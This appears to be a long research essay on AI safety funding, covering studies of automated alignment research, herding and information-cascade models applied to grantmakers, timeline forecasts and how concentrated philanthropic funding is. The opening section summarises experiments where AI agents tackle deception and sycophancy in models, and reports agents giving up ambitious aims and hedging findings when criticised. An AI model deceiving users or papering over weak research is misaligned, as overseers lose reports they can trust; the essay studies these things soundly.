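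Alignment experiments test more directly whether human ideas help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models, and kept improving their scores on public benchmarks for up to 48 hours. For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers, given up to eight hours each, also contributed a total of 30 ideas.

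The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because only they could revise their methods. A second comparison matters more for Nesov's argument. The team ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and the two sets of runs reached similar scores.

This is evidence against a strong version of his argument, in which AI needs human guidance to do any useful alignment research. It is weaker evidence about theory, because a proposal written in a day is a poor substitute for years of partial progress, and because agents in both sets had a survey of the existing human literature. When Chen and colleagues removed that survey in a single test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement, down from 29%.

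The agents also tended to follow the dominant approach in that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published idea. If future systems behave the same way, they may neglect a line of research with few papers unless someone directs them to it, which is the situation Nesov had in mind.

Agents do much worse when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

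The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small, badly designed tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of rethinking the research. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

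Foundational theory is closer to these open-ended questions than to improving a benchmark score, so the agents' weakness could make human theory either more or less useful. An agent that abandons a good idea after one poor test might benefit from a human explanation of why the idea deserves more effort, but it might also abandon the human theory just as quickly.

People will still have to check whatever the AI produces. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect automated alignment research to contain systematic errors that are harder to find than human ones, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Formal proof removes only part of this difficulty. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did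 not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution.

The reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues could explain what was wrong with the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Unfinished theory could help direct research by future AI systems, but if the theorists have left the field, few people will be able to tell whether the AI has continued their work correctly. On this evidence, a funder that wants AI to continue a slow line of research later has more reason to keep a few experts working on it than to pay for many unfinished papers.

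## Models and laboratory experiments on herding among researchers

People with good judgement can all make the same mistake if they watch one another's choices. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. All of them start out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the better one. Each also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A.

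The second person can infer the first person's tip. That tip cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51% and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people eat at A, although the tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better. Banerjee thinks academics are influenced in the same way when they choose a topic because it is "hot".

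### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, each person copies earlier choices, so later choices add no new evidence. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often the copied choice is wrong.

Their model can be applied to funders who decide one after another whether a slow line of research is still worth paying for. At first, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each funder studies the question privately and gets the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. She can see what earlier funders decided but not why. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows the result of her own study.

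The first funder has only her own study to follow. The second also follows her own study, because if it conflicts with the first funder's decision, the two cancel out. The third funder can therefore infer the results of both studies from the two decisions.

| First two studies | Probability | What the third funder does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | Copies the right decision |
| Both wrong | 9% | Copies the wrong decision |
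| One right, one wrong | 42% | Follows her own study |

If the first two funders agree, the third copies them even if her own study contradicts them, because two studies outweigh one. The fourth knows the third would have copied in any case, so she still has only two earlier studies to go on, and she copies too. So does everyone after her. If the first two disagree, the third and fourth are in the same position as the first and second were.

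The copied decision is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%, however many funders follow it. If 21 funders had instead pooled their studies and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 3% of the time. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten funders is only about 1%. In the original model, people whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin, which makes the second person's agreement weaker evidence and raises the chance that the copied choice is wrong to about 25%.

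Each of these funders is acting reasonably. A funder whose own study disagrees with the others' decisions has a 70% chance of being right if she copies them, but only a 30% chance if she follows her study. However, funders who began with independent evidence can end up making perfectly correlated decisions, so an observer who treats agreement among twenty funders as twenty independent judgements will be far too confident.

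Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a group can do worse when its best-informed member decides first. If the first person is slightly better informed than the others, the second copies her immediately and the cascade rests on one person's evidence. Later people would be better off if the first were slightly worse informed, because the second would then use their own judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe how a referee becomes more likely to reject a paper after hearing that another journal has rejected it, and more likely still after hearing of two rejections. A grant application could suffer in the same way if funders tell one another whom they have turned down.

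Cascades are easy to break because little evidence supports them. In the funding example, one public finding as reliable as a single private study is enough to make the next funder use her own judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a sequence of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without public findings, the group settles on the right choice 81% of the time. An average of one public finding in the whole sequence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

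Crowds can also change direction too often. In another of their examples, everyone knows there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes partway through the sequence. The crowd reverses more than 9% of the time, because people are unsure whether anything has changed and have little evidence for the earlier choice.

These results depend on people making choices that hide most of what they know. Banerjee points out that if people state their best estimate of a quantity, others can infer the information behind each estimate, and the estimates converge on the truth. Critics have raised a similar objection for investors who can vary how much they invest. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, reply that herds return once investors can also choose when to act. A funder that publishes its whole forecast and its reasons reveals far more than one that only approves or refuses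 a grant, so cascades are more likely in grant decisions than in published timelines.

### Being wrong in company

The people in these models care only about choosing well, but grantmakers and researchers also care about their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that concern for reputation can lead investment managers to mimic one another and ignore what they privately know.

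In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarises the key assumption that able managers observe parts of the same truth, while poor managers observe unrelated noise. Able managers therefore tend to be wrong together when something unpredictable happens. A manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else may have been able but unlucky, while one who is wrong alone looks incompetent, so a manager with private doubts has a reason to follow the others.

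Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that shared blame strengthens this kind of herding but is not necessary for it. In an invented example of their result, a project has a 55% chance of working, gaining 1 if it works and losing 2 if it fails. Managers' private signals are right 70% of the time on average, and employers judge managers by whether their predictions come true.

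The first manager gets a good signal, which raises the chance of success to 74%, and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels the good one and brings the chance back to 55%. Investing would now lose 0.35 on average, so his employer would want him to refuse. But the project is still more likely to succeed than fail, so he protects his reputation by investing.

Slow research differs from these investments because its results may arrive many years after the grant, or never. Until then, a grantmaker's reputation depends largely on whether colleagues find her judgement sensible, which could strengthen the pressure to agree. Agreeing could also let her avoid being judged at all. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who "hide in the herd" for this reason. None of these models was fitted to philanthropic grants, so they give a reason to look for reputational herding among funders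 but no estimate of how common it is.

### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model with two urns. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six participants took turns: each saw one ball drawn from the urn in private, then announced to the group which urn they thought it was. Each correct guess earned $2.

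A single ball indicates the correct urn two thirds of the time. In the version with these urns, cascades were possible in 56 rounds and formed in 41 (73%). Some settled on the wrong urn. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and also observed substantial cascades.

Later evidence suggests that people in such games copy too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments, which included 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own signal, most did not. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, though any odds above even would have justified it.

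This may help explain why some possible cascades never formed in the urn experiment. If two people have named one urn and the third sees a ball that points to the other, the odds are exactly 2 to 1 that her ball is misleading. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute Weizsäcker's estimates in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Participants who stubbornly follow their own information earn less but help everyone who comes later. If the second person in Banerjee's example had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone else. The stubbornness seen in these experiments makes them weak support for the idea that people herd by temperament. They are also a poor guide to reputational pressure among funders, since participants in the standard game are paid for correct answers and their careers are not at stake.

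Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, studied numerical estimates, which are closer to timelines. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions on subjects such as Switzerland's population density and crime figures. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average, every individual estimate, or neither, depending on the condition.

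When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate. The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that individual students became more accurate on average. Both findings can be true, because people with extreme estimates can improve by moving towards the average even if the average does not change.

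A grantmaker who reads other people's forecasts may improve her own in the same way but also remove a disagreement that was useful to the field. In the earlier model with several funders, the slow line of research kept some of its funding only because some funders disagreed with the average.

### Choosing what to work on

A research community may need only a few of its members to choose the right approach. Banerjee's main model has many options, and only one is right. Suppose half the people have a lead and half of the leads are correct. If each person sees the earlier choices, there is a one in three chance that nobody picks the right option, however many people take part. If they chose without seeing one another's choices, about a quarter of a large group would pick it.

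Banerjee found that people copy each other less when there is an extra reward for being first, as he says there is in academia. Some copying remains, because a large enough crowd can still persuade someone that her own lead is wrong.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who want credit may spread across approaches better than scientists who care only about the truth. Suppose ten researchers can choose between a fast approach with a 60% chance of solving a problem and a slow one with a 30% chance. At most one approach can work, and two researchers are enough to make it succeed. The community has a 60% chance of solving the problem if all ten choose the fast approach, but a 90% chance if at least two work on each.

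Competition for credit can produce this division. If researchers on the successful approach share the credit equally, seven will choose the fast approach and three the slow one. Each of the seven can expect 8.6% of the credit, and one who switched to the slow approach would expect only 7.5%. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) defends the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. The custom discourages researchers from duplicating work that others are likely to finish, which is useful because a second discovery adds little for society.

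This incentive could also weaken the effect of a timeline update. If the update in the earlier model cut the chances of earning credit as much as it cut each line's chance of finishing in time, two of the ten researchers would still do best on the slow approach. But they would need funding to stay, and a single funder applying the yes-or-no rule would fund neither.

Communication between researchers can also lead them to abandon a good approach. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated scientists choosing between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method she currently thinks is better, then shares her results with the colleagues she is connected to. If early trials of the new method go badly by chance and everyone sees them, everyone may drop it, and then nobody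 produces the results that would correct the mistake.

When researchers have fewer connections, the unlucky results reach fewer people, so others keep testing the new method. Sparsely connected communities in Zollman's simulations reached the right answer more often but took longer. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he compared this with research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that strong initial opinions can preserve diversity, but combining them with sparse communication can leave a community divided for too long.

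The effect is less general than these papers might suggest. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the size of the community, the amount of data from each round and how much better one method was than the other. Dense communication did harm only in a small part of the range, where there were few researchers, little data and little difference between the methods. When the problem was easier, well-connected communities were about as reliable as sparsely connected ones, and faster.

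Agent foundations has few researchers and little decisive evidence, so it is closer to the conditions in which dense communication does harm. But the simulated scientists in Zollman's model can count successes and failures after every trial, which theorists cannot do without agreed definitions. The simulations therefore support the general point that researchers who abandon an approach also stop producing evidence about it, but they cannot show how much AI safety researchers should communicate.

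### Telling herding from shared evidence

Suppose ten funders shorten their timelines in the same month and cut the same line of research. All ten may have reacted independently to a striking new result, or two may have reacted to the result and the other eight may have followed those two. The public record would look the same in both cases, and models and urn experiments cannot show which one happened.

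To tell shared evidence from social influence, a researcher would have to record each funder's forecast privately just after the new result appeared, before anyone saw how the others had reacted, and then again afterwards. Shared evidence would explain the agreement if the private forecasts had already moved as far as the later ones, and social influence would explain it if they moved only after the funders saw one another's views. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) used a related method, eliciting participants' beliefs to separate cascades from other cases in which people act alike.

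Funders may be learning sensibly from one another, so they would also need to forecast something that can be checked soon, such as next year's benchmark scores. If their forecasts converged without becoming more accurate, as happened with the groups in Zurich, that would suggest herding. An equivalent test for grants would compare each funder's final decision with a recommendation it wrote before learning what the others had decided.

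## Surveys, forecasts and testimony on how far timeline beliefs are shared

A researcher would need funders' private forecasts to tell whether funders hold similar timelines because they saw the same evidence or because they copied each other, but funders rarely publish any forecast with probabilities. Surveys, public forecasts and funders' statements give a rougher picture.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quoted a timeline had worked it out themselves. He thought they were treating one another's views as independent evidence, when those views might all come from the same ten or so people. If he was right, any one of those ten could shift many other forecasts by changing their mind.

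### Whom people rely on

That month he asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong, websites where people discuss AI risk, to name the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people replied. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), respondents named their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), each at least twice as often as any other source. The next most common answers were Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

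He put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions and arguments. So three of the five other people respondents named most often were not fully independent of one another. Cotra and Karnofsky had both worked for the field's largest funder. Researchers who relied on them would tend to share that funder's outlook even if they never applied to it for money.

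The survey is small and four years old. Anyone could answer it, and Clarke doubted that the respondents were typical even of forum users, let alone of people who make decisions based on timelines. Respondents also differed in what they counted as deferring rather than judging for themselves. A commenter pointed out that some may have claimed an independent view because their peers admire people who have one. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources were themselves deferring to the popular ones. Both problems would make the survey understate deference. But respondents named a wider variety of people than Clarke had expected.

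The biggest gap is that he recorded the order of people's sources but not how much weight each one carried. Suppose everyone's timeline update is an average of one shared source's update, with weight w, and an independent update of their own, with weight 1 − w. If the two kinds of update vary equally, the correlation between any two people's updates is

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

A weight of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.16, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a weight of 0.7 gives 0.84. Someone who ranked Cotra first could have any of these weights in mind. If funders gave a shared source a weight of 0.5, the threshold model above implies that the effective number of funders could never exceed about three.

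### Forecasts from inside the largest funder

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, is an example of how one person's assumption can spread. She estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, using the computing power of the human brain and other biological quantities as guides. She then projected when cheaper computing, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make such training possible. Her median estimate for that date was 2050.

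In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, found ways of training such a system with less compute more plausible, and seen faster progress than she expected. By this forecast, an eight-year project that began in 2022 still had an 85% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrived, so the ten-year shift in her median gave funders little reason to abandon such a project.

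Clarke ran his survey two months after this revision. The revision could have moved many forecasts at once, but he did not ask respondents what their timelines had been before and after it.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later compared the report's assumptions with events. Cotra's estimates of the price of computing and of companies' willingness to pay for it were close. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this part than on any other. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed to a published measurement in which efficiency doubled every 16 months, whereas she had assumed two and a half years. She had deliberately chosen a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on narrow benchmarks than on a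 general task. Her caution was reasonable, but everyone who adopted her median also adopted this guess and would have shared its error.

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, believes that mistakenly long timelines at Open Philanthropy, and in the effective altruism community around it, controlled funding. If he is right, a shared belief that AI will arrive late can lead funders to neglect urgent work, just as a shared belief that it will arrive early can lead them to drop slow work. But he was asking readers to check his belief, and grant records would be better evidence for it than his recollection.

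Published forecasts may also be a poor guide to what people around a funder believed. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018, two years before Cotra's report, hosted by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential because they feared drawing others into AI development. This account rests on one person's memory, and the commenter could not describe the talk in detail.

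By 2025 Open Philanthropy was writing about much earlier dates. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it told applicants that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that AI might automate most knowledge work in a few years. The call offered about $40 million across 21 research areas but set a high bar for proposals in three of them: new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and more transparent designs for language models.

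Short timelines did not necessarily count against ambitious work. Open Philanthropy also wrote that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, and that there might still be enough time for it. It invited theoretical work on how models generalise, and gave top priority to the mathematical problem of estimating how often a model will misbehave when the behaviour is too rare to observe by sampling. It also admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew, so a high bar for unfamiliar ideas could reflect their expertise as easily as their timelines.

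Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, leads its AI grantmaking. In its statement on scaling up, she attributes her shorter timelines to rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, revenue growth at the leading AI companies and her own daily use of AI. She gives no median year, so outsiders cannot tell how much her timelines shortened. Her deputy, Rosenfeld (2026), told family and friends in *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* that AI could transform the world in the coming years.

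*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. They can reject its advice. But if they take their timelines from it as well as their grant recommendations, counting their views on timelines as dozens of separate opinions would be a serious mistake.

### Whether forecasts move together

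Most published forecasts have moved toward shorter timelines over several years. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces a graph from the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast fell within five years from about 50 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about 5. Timelines in large surveys of AI researchers shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. People now call a timeline of 10 to 20 years "long", though it used to count as short.

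Over shorter periods, forecasters have often moved in opposite directions. For example, Kokotajlo moved later from a median of 2027 for the automation of remote jobs, while Erdil moved earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gave medians for the full automation of coding of 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with him. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved both medians earlier again in April 2026. On Metaculus, however, the median for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028.

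A forecaster's median can also move later just because time passes without the event happening. If transformative AI has not arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo will have to discard the 28% he gave to earlier dates and rescale the rest, which moves his median from 2030 to about January 2033. The same happens to some degree to every forecaster who allows for early arrival, so medians can move later together even if no forecaster copies another. This may explain some of the Metaculus movement. Anyone measuring correlated updates should first remove this drift, and should compare forecasts of the same event.

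The AI Futures reversal happened in less time than a doctorate takes. A student who started in autumn 2023 would have been in her third year in April 2026. A funder that followed Kokotajlo's median would have grown more willing to support her, then less willing, even if her research had stayed the same.

Events in 2025 and 2026 also show how shared evidence can push people towards either longer or shorter timelines. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes reasoning models that became much better at mathematics and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. This moved a senior employee of one AI company towards longer timelines. By January 2026, many people thought that new coding agents were overcoming the problem. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews later evidence, including AI companies' soaring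 revenue, which also impressed Oehlsen, and a graph from the research organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete. It also gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts on 14 January 2026 for the year's AI progress. By 5 March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) records a similar change, from expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be a good deal faster. Both forecasters watch software agents closely, so they could easily have reached this view without copying each other. They could also both be misled if success at programming is a poor guide to other work.

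These forecasters know one another, however. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* acknowledges comments or discussion from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Such contact has not made everyone agree, since the post gives the AI company Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true. But comments on drafts can spread assumptions as well as correct mistakes, so three forecasts from this circle are probably weaker evidence than three from people who have never met.

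Forecasters outside the AI safety community often expect AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median date of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A donor who consulted both this panel and *AI 2027* would find real disagreement.

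Many people's timelines never become public. Braun, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, thinks most staff at leading AI companies keep quiet because they fear their employer's reaction, don't want to stand out, or don't post in public. He proposed that they all state their beliefs on the same day, so that nobody had to go first. If people speak up mainly when their peers agree, published forecasts will look more alike than private ones.

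### Pay, milestones and ambitious research

Researchers can leave slow research even when nobody's timeline changes. In a 2026 post celebrating researchers whose ambitious projects had not succeeded, Braun argued that jobs and funding both discourage such work. He used "ambitious" mainly for attempts to solve fundamental problems, such as those in agent foundations and the theory of deep learning. He guessed that one independent researcher he admires could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety work.

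Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs but not about funding. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, had pursued its research. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out exactly how a trained network computes its answers, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and he could not name an ambitious line of research that deserved more encouragement.

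Shlegeris's objection matters for the claim about timelines because a funder who shares his view would reject some slow projects however long it expected timelines to be. He may be wrong about interpretability, since nobody can observe what its researchers would have achieved elsewhere.

Braun replied that ambitious proposals are hard to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones. He thought this was probably true in any field and did not claim that AI safety grantmakers could easily fix it, but he said more varied sources of funding would help. None of this depends on when AI arrives, though a shorter timeline would make funders even less patient with projects that take years to show results.

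A Coefficient Giving grantmaker said the organisation had made about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. The grantmaker said this was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends, but did not claim it was enough. The figure is strong evidence that the largest funder had not abandoned mathematical safety research, but it does not show how many of the projects needed many years, or how much the funder would have spent with longer timelines.

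Another commenter thought only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most unusual proposals, and would have liked the same 10 to 20 people to judge all of them. These people have strong opinions and favourite approaches. The commenter was about 80% confident and had never been present when a funder decided on such a project. If the estimate is roughly right, funders with different timelines could still reject the same proposal because they had asked the same few experts.

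## Grant records on how concentrated AI safety funding is

Grant records show how much money would move if a single funder changed its mind, though not which experts that funder consulted. Manifund summarises these records in its AI Safety Funder Bulletin. The 1 November 2026 edition lists thirteen funders, along with the amounts most of them gave in 2025 and the amount each might give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
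|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72.2% | $1,000M | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 10.6% | $200M | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5.3% | $100M | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | | $100M | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6.2% | $64M | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | 2.6% | $40M | 2.2% |
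| Five smaller funders | $17M | 3.0% | $53M | 2.9% |
| Total | $566M | | $1,852M | |

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes fast grants for time-sensitive work. The smaller funders are Schmidt Sciences, the training organisation BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund, which succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund.

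The sum of squared shares in the model above is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration. It is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder, and its inverse is the effective number of funders if they decide independently.

The index is 0.54 for 2025, with Coefficient Giving's share contributing 0.52 of that, and the effective number of funders is about 1.8. For 2026, the index falls to 0.33 and the effective number rises to 3.0.

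Nearly all of this rise comes from five funders that have no 2025 giving in the table, mainly the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis. Among the eight funders with figures for both years, the effective number of funders rises only from 1.8 to 2.0, and Coefficient Giving still supplies 70% of the money in 2026. The field will become less concentrated only if the other five spend what Manifund expects.

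### How far the figures can be trusted

Manifund calls its numbers best guesses, and some of them measure different things. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving adds up two public lists, $324 million from the AI fund and $85 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's share is 69% and the effective number is 2.0 if we instead use the $351 million it reports for AI safety, or 67% and 2.1 if we count only the AI fund.

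The public lists are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The public list for the whole AI fund has only 189 grants for 2025. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, isn't on the list. That grant is larger than the $157 million that the other funders in the table gave in total in 2025.

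Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for all catastrophic risks, so some of it will go to work on pandemics. In April, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million this year, according to a notice in *Open Thread 428*. If $900 million is left for AI, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 51% and the effective number rises to 3.3. Macroscopic's $100 million is also an upper limit on its AI funding, because it covers other causes, including animal welfare.

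Most of the figures in the 2026 column are plans, and plans in this field have been both too low and too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, then recommended $63 million. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but about six months later it said it expected to pass $1 billion. The Navigation Fund, entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never materialised.

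The most uncertain figure is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which Manifund estimated from a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and had more to come. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by 1 November. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total would be 62% and the effective number would be 2.4.

Other faults make less difference. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund also put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, which is counted twice for the same reason. Astralis has no entry for 2025, though it distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $20 million of that fell in 2025, the effective number for the year would be 2.0.

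Manifund leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and most government money. Another $148 million from these sources would reduce Coefficient Giving's 2026 share to half. The UK Alignment Project alone has over £27 million, though not all for one year, and the chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. Whether this funding belongs in the calculation depends on who could use it. A mathematician who loses a philanthropic grant would have to take a job at a company to benefit from its internal safety budget, and she can't use computing time to replace her salary.

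When each correction is applied separately, the effective number is between 1.8 and 3.3. So the first part of the claim, that a few sources supply most of the money, holds for philanthropic funding.

The number of people who choose the grants is also small. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that between 30 and 60 people worldwide do this work. Manifund's staff estimates total a higher 140 because they include some of each funder's operations staff. Of those 140, 75 (54%) are at Coefficient Giving, the same as its share of the money.

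### Separate funds with the same donor

The table lists each fund as a separate source, although Tallinn and Moskovitz each give through more than one. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in grants, with Tallinn as its only funder. In the 2026 main round, Tallinn accounted for $34.1 million and Moskovitz for $29.0 million, so all the growth came from Moskovitz.

When Lightcone Commons launched in July, its provisional donor list showed $10 million from Tallinn, conditional on others matching it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz.

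If we regroup the 2026 figures by donor and count all of Coefficient Giving's money as Moskovitz and Tuna's, the effective number falls only from 3.0 to 2.9, because Coefficient Giving was already large. The overlap matters more to applicants Coefficient Giving has turned down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to be an alternative with a different donor, but 46% of the money in its main round now comes from Moskovitz.

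Counting all of Coefficient Giving's money this way goes a little too far, because over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much of that $200 million went to AI. Even if nearly all of it did, Good Ventures would still have supplied about half of Coefficient Giving's $409 million.

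The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its own evaluators, so it could use Moskovitz's money to support a project that Coefficient Giving's staff had rejected because its results would come too late. But if Moskovitz changed his mind about slow research, or lost much of his fortune, both funds could shrink at once.

The earlier formula for several funders accounts for both unequal shares and correlated decisions. If the decisions of every pair of funders in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of funders would be 1.5 for 2026, not 3.0, and 1.3 for 2025. The 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual correlation.

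### Donors with shares in AI companies

Several of these donors were early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies whose risks they now pay others to study. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021. Other investors in that round included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (who funds Schmidt Sciences) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). Tallinn and the Center also invested in the second round.

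The funders that depend on these investors, together with the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a stake in OpenAI, account for about 77% of the money in the 2026 column. This is only a rough measure of how widespread the exposure is, because the investors may have sold their shares since, and the announcements don't show how much of anyone's fortune was in AI to begin with.

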